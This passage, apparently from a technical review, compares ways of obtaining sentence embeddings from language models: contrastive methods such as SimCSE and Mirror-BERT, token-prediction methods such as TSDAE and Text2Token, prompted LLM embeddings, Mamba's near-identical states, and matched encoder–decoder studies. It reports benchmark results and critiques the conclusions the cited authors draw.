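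In the last row, the two copies are again identical, yet the score is far lower. This is probably because each sentence gets its own mask, so the network can push sentences apart by amplifying the random noise. Ordinary dropout discourages this because the noise differs between two copies of one sentence.

Training on pairs that carry more information gave worse results. Pairing a sentence with its neighbour in a text gave 67.1 on the same set. Pairing it with a copy that had one word deleted gave 75.9, and with a copy that had one word replaced by a synonym, 77.4.

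### Random strings

Mirror-BERT, which Liu, Vulić and colleagues (2021) describe in *Fast, Effective, and Self-Supervised*, came out at about the same time and uses the same loss. Besides dropout, it replaces five consecutive characters in one copy with a mask marker. Training on 10,000 unlabelled sentences took under a minute on two graphics cards and raised BERT's mean over the seven STS sets from 49.3 to 74.3. In three tests with different models, performance peaked at 10,000 to 20,000 examples and then slowly fell.

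Liu and colleagues also trained RoBERTa with neither dropout nor masking, so that training only pushed the embeddings of different sentences apart. The average score was 68.2, compared with 75.3 for the full method and 18.0 for RoBERTa before training. Pushing apart therefore seems to account for almost nine tenths of the gain, but the starting score of 18.0 is suspiciously low. The PromptBERT team got 53.49 for the same kind of average, and with that starting score the share is about two thirds.

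The most extreme test used meaningless strings of random letters and digits. The scores are Spearman correlations on Multi-SimLex, a set of English word pairs with human similarity ratings, so they measure performance on single words, not sentences.

| Model | Word similarity |
|---|---|
| fastText (static word vectors) | 52.8 |
| BERT, averaged | 26.7 |
| Trained on real words | 55.6 |
| Trained on random strings | 39.3 |
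| Trained on random strings, higher learning rate | 48.1 |

With the higher learning rate, contrastive training on random strings gives about three quarters of the gain from training on real words. BERT can't have learned English from random strings, so it must already have had the knowledge of word similarity, in a form that cosine similarity didn't show. Liu and colleagues conclude that the training "rewires" what the model knows. They mention similar trends for sentences but give no scores, so the evidence for sentence embeddings is weaker.

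They credit much of the gain to a more even spread of the vectors. Their isotropy score, which is 1 for a perfectly even spread, rose from 0.169 to 0.599 for words. For sentences it rose only from 0.222 to 0.265, although the STS score rose by 25 points, so the narrowness of the cone is again a poor guide to quality.

### Which layers change

Fuster-Baggetto and Fresno computed STS scores from every layer of BERT and SimCSE. The two models score about the same in the lower layers, and both models' scores drop after the first layer. SimCSE pulls ahead only around the ninth of twelve layers. Up to that point, leaving out stopwords and punctuation has nearly the same effect on both models, but in the top layers it makes almost no difference to SimCSE, perhaps because SimCSE already gives these tokens little weight.

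They interpret this to mean that BERT already encodes meaning, and that contrastive training removes other information from the last layers so that cosine similarity can reflect that meaning. The results with random strings support this interpretation. But similar scores in the lower layers don't prove that the vectors there are similar, and contrastive training doesn't remove every bias. The gap between word fragments and whole words is larger in SimCSE than in BERT, though this apparently does no harm.

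### Predicting tokens from the sentence vector

Masked-word training may produce poor sentence embeddings because it predicts tokens, or because it predicts them from the wrong vectors. The evidence so far doesn't show which, but models that predict tokens from a single sentence vector help to separate the two explanations.

Wang, Reimers and Gurevych (2021), in *TSDAE*, delete 60% of the words in a sentence at random and feed the rest to BERT. A decoder then has to reconstruct the whole sentence. It predicts each word with a softmax over the vocabulary, as in masked-word training, but its only information about the input is BERT's CLS vector. They discard the decoder after training.

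They compared TSDAE with further masked-word training and with SimCSE, all starting from BERT. For the STS benchmark, they trained the models on Wikipedia. For four specialist collections (questions from two sets of technical forums, tweets, and titles of scientific papers), they trained on unlabelled text from the collection itself. Scores on these four are average precision in finding matching texts.

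| Further training | STS benchmark | Specialist tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Masked words | 47.3 | 52.9 |
| TSDAE | 66.0 | 55.2 |
| SimCSE | 73.8 | 50.6 |

More masked-word training left the benchmark score unchanged at about 47. Moving the prediction to the sentence vector raised it by almost 19 points, and SimCSE added another eight.

On the specialist tasks, even plain masked-word training beats SimCSE. BERT without further training scores 46.3, about the same as averaged GloVe vectors. Wang and colleagues suggest that removing words from the input makes the embeddings more robust. They criticize STS tests for containing as many similar pairs as dissimilar ones, whereas a search engine has to find a few matches among many texts. The specialist tasks also measure something different from STS. On the scientific titles, where masked-word training has its biggest lead, two papers match if they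 are cited, read or viewed together. This is closer to relatedness than to sameness of meaning, and we would expect word prediction to capture relatedness.

However, a lower prediction loss doesn't mean better embeddings. Wang and colleagues also started TSDAE from T5, a model that had already learned to reconstruct text. This gave a lower training loss than starting from BERT (1.3 compared with 2.7), but also a lower score on the specialist tasks (31.7 compared with 55.2).

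de la Selle (2026), in *From Transcription to Semantic Corpus Analysis*, compares the two methods on Latin and measures what they do to the vectors. Both start from LaBerta, a masked language model for Latin, and have to find the Bible verse behind each of 1,189 sentences in which Augustine quotes or alludes to scripture. There are 37,227 verses to choose from. The margin in the table is how far the cosines of true pairs lie above those of random pairs, in standard deviations.

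| Model | Average cosine | Uniformity | Margin | Right verse ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LaBerta | 0.46 | −2.08 | 3.1 | 42% |
| With TSDAE | 0.67 | −1.28 | 3.2 | 40% |
| With SimCSE | 0.26 | −2.89 | 6.0 | 61% |

TSDAE makes the cone narrower, so it brings true pairs closer together only because it brings all pairs closer. De la Selle explains that TSDAE uses the sentence vector only as input to the decoder, so its loss doesn't directly constrain cosines, whereas SimCSE's loss is computed from them. Across eight models, the margin has a Spearman correlation of 0.90 with the share of verses ranked first, compared with −0.62 for the average cosine.

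TSDAE did better than SimCSE at detecting whether a sentence contains any biblical reference. The comparison is somewhat uneven because TSDAE trained on about 184,000 sentences and SimCSE on a few thousand from the work under test. Most results also come from a single training run.

*Text2Token* (An, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) goes further by using no decoder. It starts from the observation that if you pass a text embedding from a large, contrastively trained next-word model through the model's original output layer, the highest-scoring words tend to be the key words of the text. For a sentence about the noori, a stringed instrument that sounds like a djembe, these words include "drum" and "instrument". An and colleagues reverse this and train the embedding to predict such words.

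The embedding e is the vector of the last token in a template that prompts the model for the meaning of the text in one word, much like the templates that improved BERT without training. The output layer is a fixed matrix W. Training minimizes the Kullback–Leibler divergence between softmax(We) and a target distribution over the vocabulary, in two stages with different targets.

The target for the first 500 steps comes from the text's own nouns, names and adjectives, weighted by TF-IDF. (Taken literally, the formula also gives every word that isn't in the text a weight of e⁰, or 1. Over a vocabulary of more than 100,000 that would make the target almost flat, so the sum presumably covers only the selected words.) The target for the last 200 steps can include words that the text doesn't contain. It scores each word by

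Q / (Q + Q̄)

where Q is the untrained model's probability for the word given this text and Q̄ is its average probability over many texts. If "drum" has a Q of 0.01 and a Q̄ of 0.0001, it scores 0.99, while a word that is equally likely everywhere scores 0.5. A softmax with a very low temperature then puts nearly all the weight on the highest scores.

An and colleagues tested the method on 41 datasets from the Massive Text Embedding Benchmark, which covers search, clustering, classification, STS and other tasks. These are the results for Llama3-8B, a next-word prediction model with 8 billion parameters. LLM2Vec is a contrastive method that trains in the style of SimCSE.

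| Training | STS | Retrieval | Mean of 41 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predict all words of the text equally | 56.27 | 7.86 | 40.16 |
| Text2Token | 72.86 | 41.57 | 55.25 |
| LLM2Vec | 75.55 | 22.35 | 53.29 |

Text2Token scores higher than LLM2Vec on average and much higher in retrieval, but lower on STS. The STS gap is wider with Mistral-7B than with Llama3, with Text2Token at 73.93 and LLM2Vec at 78.24. Text2Token's average lead is also inconsistent. An and colleagues tried four versions with each model, and with Mistral, the version that did best with Llama3 scores slightly below LLM2Vec.

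The first row shows that it matters a lot which words are predicted. Predicting every word equally, including "the", gives an embedding about 15 points worse on average.

Unlike masked-word training, fixing W also makes the predicted scores determine the embedding, because the vectors in W can't change to compensate when the embeddings are stretched. Two texts with the same key words must therefore end up with nearly the same vector.

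Where masked-word training applies its loss matters more than the fact that it predicts tokens. TSDAE and Text2Token also predict tokens, but they produce much better sentence embeddings because they predict from the vector that people later use, and Text2Token also chooses words that bear on the meaning of the whole text. On STS, both still score three to eight points below training that acts on cosines, so a smaller part of BERT's problem probably comes from having no cosine in the loss.

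### Why dropout is enough, and what labels add

Nobody has fully explained why pushing random sentences apart should bring out meaning. The loss treats even a paraphrase in the batch as a mismatch. A partial answer may be that paraphrases rarely occur among 64 random sentences from Wikipedia. Unrelated sentences have little in common beyond function words, punctuation and whatever BERT adds to every vector, so training weakens these features. Dropout then prevents the network from using noise to tell sentences apart. The same account would cover random strings, which also share what BERT adds to every vector.

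The pressure to separate sentences also fades quickly. With a τ of 0.05, once the other 63 sentences have cosines 0.5 below the partner's, the loss is only about 0.003, so training may stop changing the vectors before it destroys the order that BERT had learned. The starting point matters. Liu and colleagues found larger gains with stronger base models, and Gao, Yao and Chen consider the pretrained weights crucial because they provide good initial alignment.

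Labels still add about five points to SimCSE's mean score. They can teach a model that different words mean the same thing. Liu and colleagues trained PubMedBERT, a model for biomedical text, to match names of diseases and drugs to entries in a medical vocabulary. On a set of disease names from scientific papers, where matching names tend to look alike, Mirror-BERT's method raised PubMedBERT's accuracy from 77.8% to 90.9%, and SapBERT, which had learned from more than 10 million synonyms, reached 92.0%. On patients' posts, PubMedBERT scored 42.5%, Mirror-BERT's method raised that to 59.0%, and SapBERT reached 70.5%. Patients may write "HCQ" or "Plaquenil" for the same drug, and a model can't learn that the two match just by pushing different strings apart.

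In sentence pairs the pattern is less tidy. Gao, Yao and Chen tried several kinds of pairs as partners, with these scores on the development set:

| Pairs | Score |
|---|---|
| Same sentence, dropout only | 82.5 |
| Duplicate questions from Quora | 81.8 |
| Captions of the same photograph | 81.4 |
| 5 million paraphrases made by machine translation | 78.7 |
| Inference pairs, second sentence must be true | 84.9 |
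| Inference pairs, second sentence is false | 77.6 |
| Must-be-true pairs, with false sentences as extra mismatches | 86.2 |

The best pairs come from the inference data. The proposed reason is that people wrote them by hand and reused fewer words. Their word overlap is 39%, compared with 60% for the Quora questions and 55% for the paraphrases. But dropout pairs have 100% overlap and still beat both the Quora questions and the paraphrases. Contradictory pairs also do nearly as well as the machine-made paraphrases, presumably because they share a topic. So neither similar meaning nor different wording is enough to predict which pairs will help.

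## Do other pretraining objectives, or more pretraining, remove the gap?

Neither has removed the gap so far. Averaged token embeddings from models that predict the next word score about as badly as BERT's, and a model pretrained on roughly 10 trillion tokens still ranks sentence pairs poorly until it gets a little contrastive training. Better pretraining does give that training a better starting point. Most recent comparisons score models only after further training, so their results can be mistaken for improvements in the raw embeddings.

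### Raw embeddings of next-word models

Next-word models use the same softmax as BERT, except that the context c contains only the text to the left, so the results about PMI and about stretching the space apply to them too. But next-word training removes one suspected cause of BERT's poor sentence embeddings, which is that people average last-layer vectors the loss rarely applies to. It masks no input tokens and applies its loss at every position, so it directly shapes the last-layer vectors of ordinary visible tokens. If BERT had no other problem, next-word models should do clearly better.

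There is reason to expect otherwise, because contexts that call for the same word, masked or not, can mean quite different things. *LLM-based Embeddings* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a sentence about a merger and one about a patient that both end in "done".

*ReverseEOL* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports STS scores for LLaMA-2-7B, a next-word model with 7 billion parameters, without further training. The third row uses the prompt `This sentence: "..." means in one word:"`, which is much like the best BERT template, and takes the vector at the end of the prompt.

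| LLaMA-2-7B embedding | STS benchmark | Mean of seven sets |
|---|---|---|
| Last token | 31.54 | 31.88 |
| Average of all tokens | 42.10 | 47.06 |
| Last token of the one-word prompt | 76.80 | 74.88 |
| The same, averaged with a run on the reversed text | 81.72 | 78.69 |

LLaMA-2-7B has over 60 times as many parameters as BERT, yet its plain average scores five points below BERT's last-layer average on the benchmark and 16 below averaged GloVe vectors. So the failure is not specific to masking. The prompt adds almost 35 points to LLaMA-2-7B's score, compared with 23 for the template in BERT, and brings the unmodified model to the level of unsupervised SimCSE (76.85), which is built on the much smaller BERT. Lin and colleagues concede that their method still falls short of embedding models trained contrastively on large datasets.

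Larger and newer models don't reliably do better, even with a prompt. With a variant of the one-word prompt, the mean score over the seven sets is 77.23 for LLaMA-2-7B, 73.34 for LLaMA-2-13B and 67.43 for Qwen3-30B-A3B, the lowest of eleven models. In the Qwen2.5 family, which ranges from 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, the 3-billion model did best. LLaMA-2-7B may have a small advantage because Lin and colleagues took its embeddings from a layer that earlier work had selected for it, but used the second-to-last layer for all the others.

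### Which layers score best

The best layer for similarity is usually near the top, but often isn't the last one. In the models that *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models* (2026) examines, scores for STS, retrieval and classification rise from the early layers to the middle, fall, then rise again, typically peaking in the last few layers. *A System 1 Decision Model for Medical Multiple-Choice Questions* (2026) cites earlier work in which intermediate layers often beat the final one across 32 embedding tasks.

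The plain average scores poorly even at a favourable layer, though. Lin and colleagues' score of 42.10 comes from layer 27 of 32, which they used for every LLaMA-2-7B embedding in their comparison.

Zhang and colleagues built sentence embeddings from attention value vectors. A token's value vector is the content it passes to the tokens that attend to it. The method averages these vectors over all tokens and several upper layers. On 14 tasks, it beat every prompt-free method based on ordinary layer outputs, and most of the prompted ones. The best single layer for value vectors was in the late middle of LLaMA-2-7B. In Qwen-3-8B, deeper layers worked better for STS and retrieval.

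They also split long documents in two and tried to match each first part to its second part. Averages of layer outputs did well only in the earliest layers, while averages of value vectors kept improving with depth. Two parts of one document share a topic and often names, so this is better evidence about relatedness than about sameness of meaning. But it suggests that, as in BERT, a layer's output has two separate functions, providing information to other positions and making the token's own prediction, while a value vector has only the first.

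### Reading in both directions

A token in a next-word model, unlike one in BERT, cannot use the words after it. Lin and colleagues work around this by running the text a second time with its words in reverse order and averaging the two embeddings, which gains 2.6 to 3.9 points over the prompts alone. However, putting the words in random order instead for the second run raises the one-word prompt's score from 74.88 to 76.74, about half the gain from reversal, so part of the benefit comes from averaging two different runs.

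One can also let a left-to-right model attend in both directions. In *Learning to Look at the Other Side*, Feng, Ma and colleagues (2025) studied two LLaMA models converted with LLM2Vec. LLM2Vec first makes this change and trains the model to predict masked tokens, using the vector at the position before each one. It then applies contrastive training, either in the style of SimCSE or with labelled pairs. Feng and colleagues trained small classifiers on the converted models to read properties from single words' vectors, such as whether a noun is animate or how concrete it is in its sentence.

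The first step alone made the vectors better at representing the words that follow and worse at representing the words that came before. It lowered the scores on most of the tests, and contrastive training usually raised them again, often above the original model's. In one test, the task is to decide whether a word has the same sense in two sentences. After contrastive training, the cosine between the word's two vectors was the most consistent way to decide, and with the smaller LLaMA it beat BERT.

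Opening attention also raised the average cosine between random words in every layer. Feng and colleagues write in their conclusion that it increased isotropy, which is the opposite of what they measured. Contrastive training with labelled pairs produced the narrowest cone of word vectors, yet those models generally did best on the tests. These results are about words, so they only suggest what would happen with sentences.

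### Mamba's nearly identical vectors

The most extreme cone so far comes from a next-word model without attention. Mamba keeps a running state, which it updates at every token:

h_t = A_t h_{t−1} + B_t u_t

Here u_t is the current input, and A_t and B_t are matrices that depend on it. The state depends on all the input up to position t, which makes it a natural candidate for a summary, but Wagh and Singh (2026) found in *Lost in State Space* that the final state of a frozen Mamba with 130 million parameters barely differs between sentences. The average cosine between the final states of random sentences was 0.9999, an angle of less than one degree. The first eight numbers in the final states for a sentence about a cat on a mat and one about quantum entanglement differ only around the fourth decimal place.

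They suspect that A lets old content decay slowly and that B pushes every sentence's state in much the same direction, but they haven't checked this. They also compared several sentence vectors on 1,500 pairs from the STS benchmark, with a frozen RoBERTa for reference. Their patch method takes Mamba's output, a transformed version of the state, at the end of every 32 tokens. Most STS sentences are shorter than that, so this is nearly the same as taking the output at the last token.

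| Vector | Average cosine | Spearman |
|---|---|---|
| Mamba, output at the end of each patch | 0.9999 | 31.6 |
| Mamba, final state | 0.9992 | 28.1 |
| Mamba, average of all outputs | 0.9966 | 23.6 |
| RoBERTa, CLS vector | 0.9985 | 53.2 |
| RoBERTa, average | 0.9839 | 65.0 |

Wagh and Singh's results don't support their view that the cone causes Mamba's low scores and that Mamba's correlations are noise. Among the three Mamba vectors, a higher average cosine goes with a higher score, and RoBERTa's CLS vector scores more than twice as high as Mamba's average despite a narrower cone. With 1,500 pairs, chance alone would rarely produce a correlation beyond 5 in either direction, so even 23.6 is well above noise.

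They also trained a classifier on the final state to judge whether sentences are grammatical. It labelled all 1,043 test sentences grammatical, including the 322 that were not. They attribute this to the classifier's input being almost the same for every sentence. But a classifier trained on the same state identified the sentiment of film reviews correctly 79.0% of the time, so the tiny differences between states carry some information about the sentence.

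Wagh and Singh attribute RoBERTa's lead to its training objective, masked prediction, but the two models also differ in architecture and training text.

### Encoders and decoders on equal terms

Okada, Sugimoto and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes Decoder-Based Sentence Embeddings Strong?*, removed most of these differences. They call masked models encoders and next-word models decoders. They trained pairs of one encoder and one decoder from scratch in English and Japanese. Both models in a pair had the same number of parameters, tokenizer, text and training budget, which was about 10 billion tokens for models with 0.5 billion parameters and 20 billion tokens for models with 1 billion. At each size, they also included a decoder already pretrained on about 10 trillion tokens.

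All the models then went through the same contrastive training, with bidirectional attention and mean pooling. The English training used 44 million loosely matched pairs, such as questions with answers, followed by 1.1 million examples that also included mismatched texts. The table gives the English results, and its average covers 37 tasks in five families, including STS.

| Model | Average, 0.5B | STS, 0.5B | Average, 1B | STS, 1B |
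|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encoder, from scratch | 53.66 | 76.04 | 54.77 | 76.72 |
| Decoder, from scratch | 52.12 | 74.10 | 52.93 | 75.45 |
| Decoder, 10 trillion tokens | 56.54 | 78.91 | 57.56 | 79.78 |

The encoder beat its matched decoder in both languages and at both sizes, by 1.5 to 4.9 points on average. The match isn't perfect, because the two differ in layer details as well as in the objective. Two other decoder designs also scored below the English 0.5B encoder, by 0.96 and 1.93 points. The encoder's lead shrank from 2.1 points to 1.5 as pretraining went from a quarter of the budget to all of it, so we can't tell from this experiment which would lead after trillions of tokens.

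More pretraining helps, but the amount of text explains only part of the gain. An adapted decoder pretrained on about 100 billion tokens scored 5.03 points higher than its counterpart trained from scratch, and one pretrained on about 18 trillion tokens scored 5.46 points higher than its own counterpart. As pretraining increased from 10 billion to 18 trillion tokens, Spearman's ρ on the STS benchmark after contrastive training rose only from 0.84 to 0.88.

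These scores all test whether better pretraining gives a better starting point. Okada and colleagues have one measurement that bears on the other claim, that better pretraining makes the raw embedding good. They tracked the English 1B decoder, pretrained on 10 trillion tokens, during contrastive training. Its averaged embeddings scored 0.39 on the benchmark's validation pairs before the first step and 0.84 after 100 steps, which used less than 1% of the loosely matched pairs. The starting score may be slightly too low, because the model had just switched to attention in both directions, which it had never used. But LLaMA-2-7B did little better with its normal left-to-right attention.

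### A narrower cone after contrastive training

Okada and colleagues also measured alignment and uniformity before and after contrastive training. Alignment generally improved, but uniformity got worse for every model trained from scratch. The only pair of uniformity values they print is for the Japanese 0.5B encoder, −1.80 before and −0.99 after. If all random pairs had the same cosine, that cosine would have risen from 0.55 to 0.75. For the decoders pretrained on 10 trillion tokens, uniformity got worse in Japanese and better in English.

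This is the reverse of what SimCSE did to BERT. The contrastive loss allows it because adding a constant to every cosine doesn't change its softmax, so a model can learn to rank the right partner first while all its vectors still point in similar directions. Neither measure predicted quality. At 0.5B, the decoder trained from scratch had the best alignment of the three kinds of model but the worst scores.

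### Which language skills go with good embeddings

To see what pretraining had taught each model, Okada and colleagues fine-tuned copies on five language tests before any contrastive training. These are the Japanese 0.5B results, with the average embedding score in the last row:

| Test | Encoder | Decoder | Decoder, 10 trillion tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence similarity | 84.62 | 77.38 | 88.32 |
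| Inference between sentences | 86.57 | 78.35 | 90.96 |
| Commonsense questions | 79.54 | 62.29 | 91.69 |
| Grammatical acceptability | 7.78 | 10.94 | 7.78 |
| Finding an answer in a passage | 74.58 | 55.65 | 72.95 |
| Average embedding score | 62.07 | 57.13 | 62.81 |

The models rank in the same order on the first three tests as on the embedding scores, in both languages and at both sizes. Okada and colleagues conclude that embedding quality is more closely related to understanding whole sentences than to locating an answer span. The evidence for this contrast is thin because it comes entirely from Japanese (in English, all five tests give the same order) and each ranking has only three models. Judging grammatical acceptability also concerns whole sentences, but it doesn't follow the pattern in Japanese either.

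### Two larger studies of the objective

Gisserot-Boukhlef, Boizard and colleagues (2025), in *Should We Still Pretrain Encoders with Masked Language Modeling?*, trained 38 models of 210 million to 1 billion parameters, mostly on 100 billion tokens, and fine-tuned them on 12 datasets. Okada and colleagues cite this work for the finding that masked training gives better representations, which is mostly right at the end of training. Among the 610-million-parameter models, the masked model beats the next-word model by 87.00 to 83.58 on classification, 79.55 to 76.20 on retrieval and 62.77 to 42.09 on answering questions from a passage, but trails slightly on labelling names in text, 92.21 to 92.69.

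But in their conclusion, Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues emphasize the strengths of next-word training. They report that it learns faster from limited data, makes fine-tuning more stable and gives better results on some tasks, and they question whether masking is always the best way to pretrain an encoder. Their strongest evidence is that, with a fixed budget, spending the first quarter of the steps on next-word prediction and the rest on masked-word prediction reliably beat masked-word prediction alone.

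The two papers disagree about small budgets. In the earlier one, next-word models led for roughly the first 24 billion tokens on classification and question answering, and for about 47 billion on retrieval. Okada and colleagues trained on 10 to 20 billion tokens and found the encoder ahead in every comparison. One difference is that they then tuned their models on tens of millions of pairs, while the earlier paper used at most 1,000 batches of 32 examples. The larger amount of contrastive tuning may erase the early advantage of next-word training, but nobody has tested this directly.

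In *Seq vs Seq*, Weller, Ricci and colleagues (2025) trained Ettin, a set of matched encoder and decoder pairs with 17 million to 1 billion parameters, on up to 2 trillion tokens. They then trained the finished decoders on another 50 billion tokens using masked language modeling. The scores below are for finding relevant passages for search queries and judging whether one sentence follows from another, both after fine-tuning.

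| Model | Search, 400M | Search, 1B | Inference, 400M | Inference, 1B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encoder | 42.24 | 43.35 | 91.3 | 91.8 |
| Decoder | 39.93 | 41.70 | 88.2 | 89.9 |
| Decoder with added masked training | 41.44 | 43.24 | 87.6 | 89.0 |

Weller and colleagues conclude that the added training doesn't make up for starting with the wrong objective. That holds for natural language inference, but in search the difference almost disappears at 1 billion parameters. They suspect that the advantage Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues found for starting with next-word training comes from a small training budget, because a masked model learns from only a fraction of the tokens it reads.

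Neither study measures raw embeddings, so both are evidence only about how good a starting point the models are for fine-tuning. Even after fine-tuning, the benefit for similarity can be small. Weller and colleagues fine-tuned several encoders for search in the same way, then scored them on a broad set of embedding tasks. On STS, the original BERT scored 74.8, Ettin's 150M encoder 74.9, and ModernBERT, a 2024 redesign, 75.3. The difference was larger on retrieval, where Ettin scored 45.7 and BERT 41.2.

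### Do people use recent encoders without contrastive training?

None of these studies uses a recent encoder for similarity without further training after pretraining. The benchmark scores for ModernBERT, Ettin and the encoders of Okada and colleagues were all measured after fine-tuning for search or contrastive training on text pairs. Okada and colleagues recommend an encoder for those starting from scratch and an existing pretrained model for those who have one, with contrastive training in both cases. The methods that skip contrastive training, such as those of Lin and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues, use large next-word models and do not simply average the last layer.
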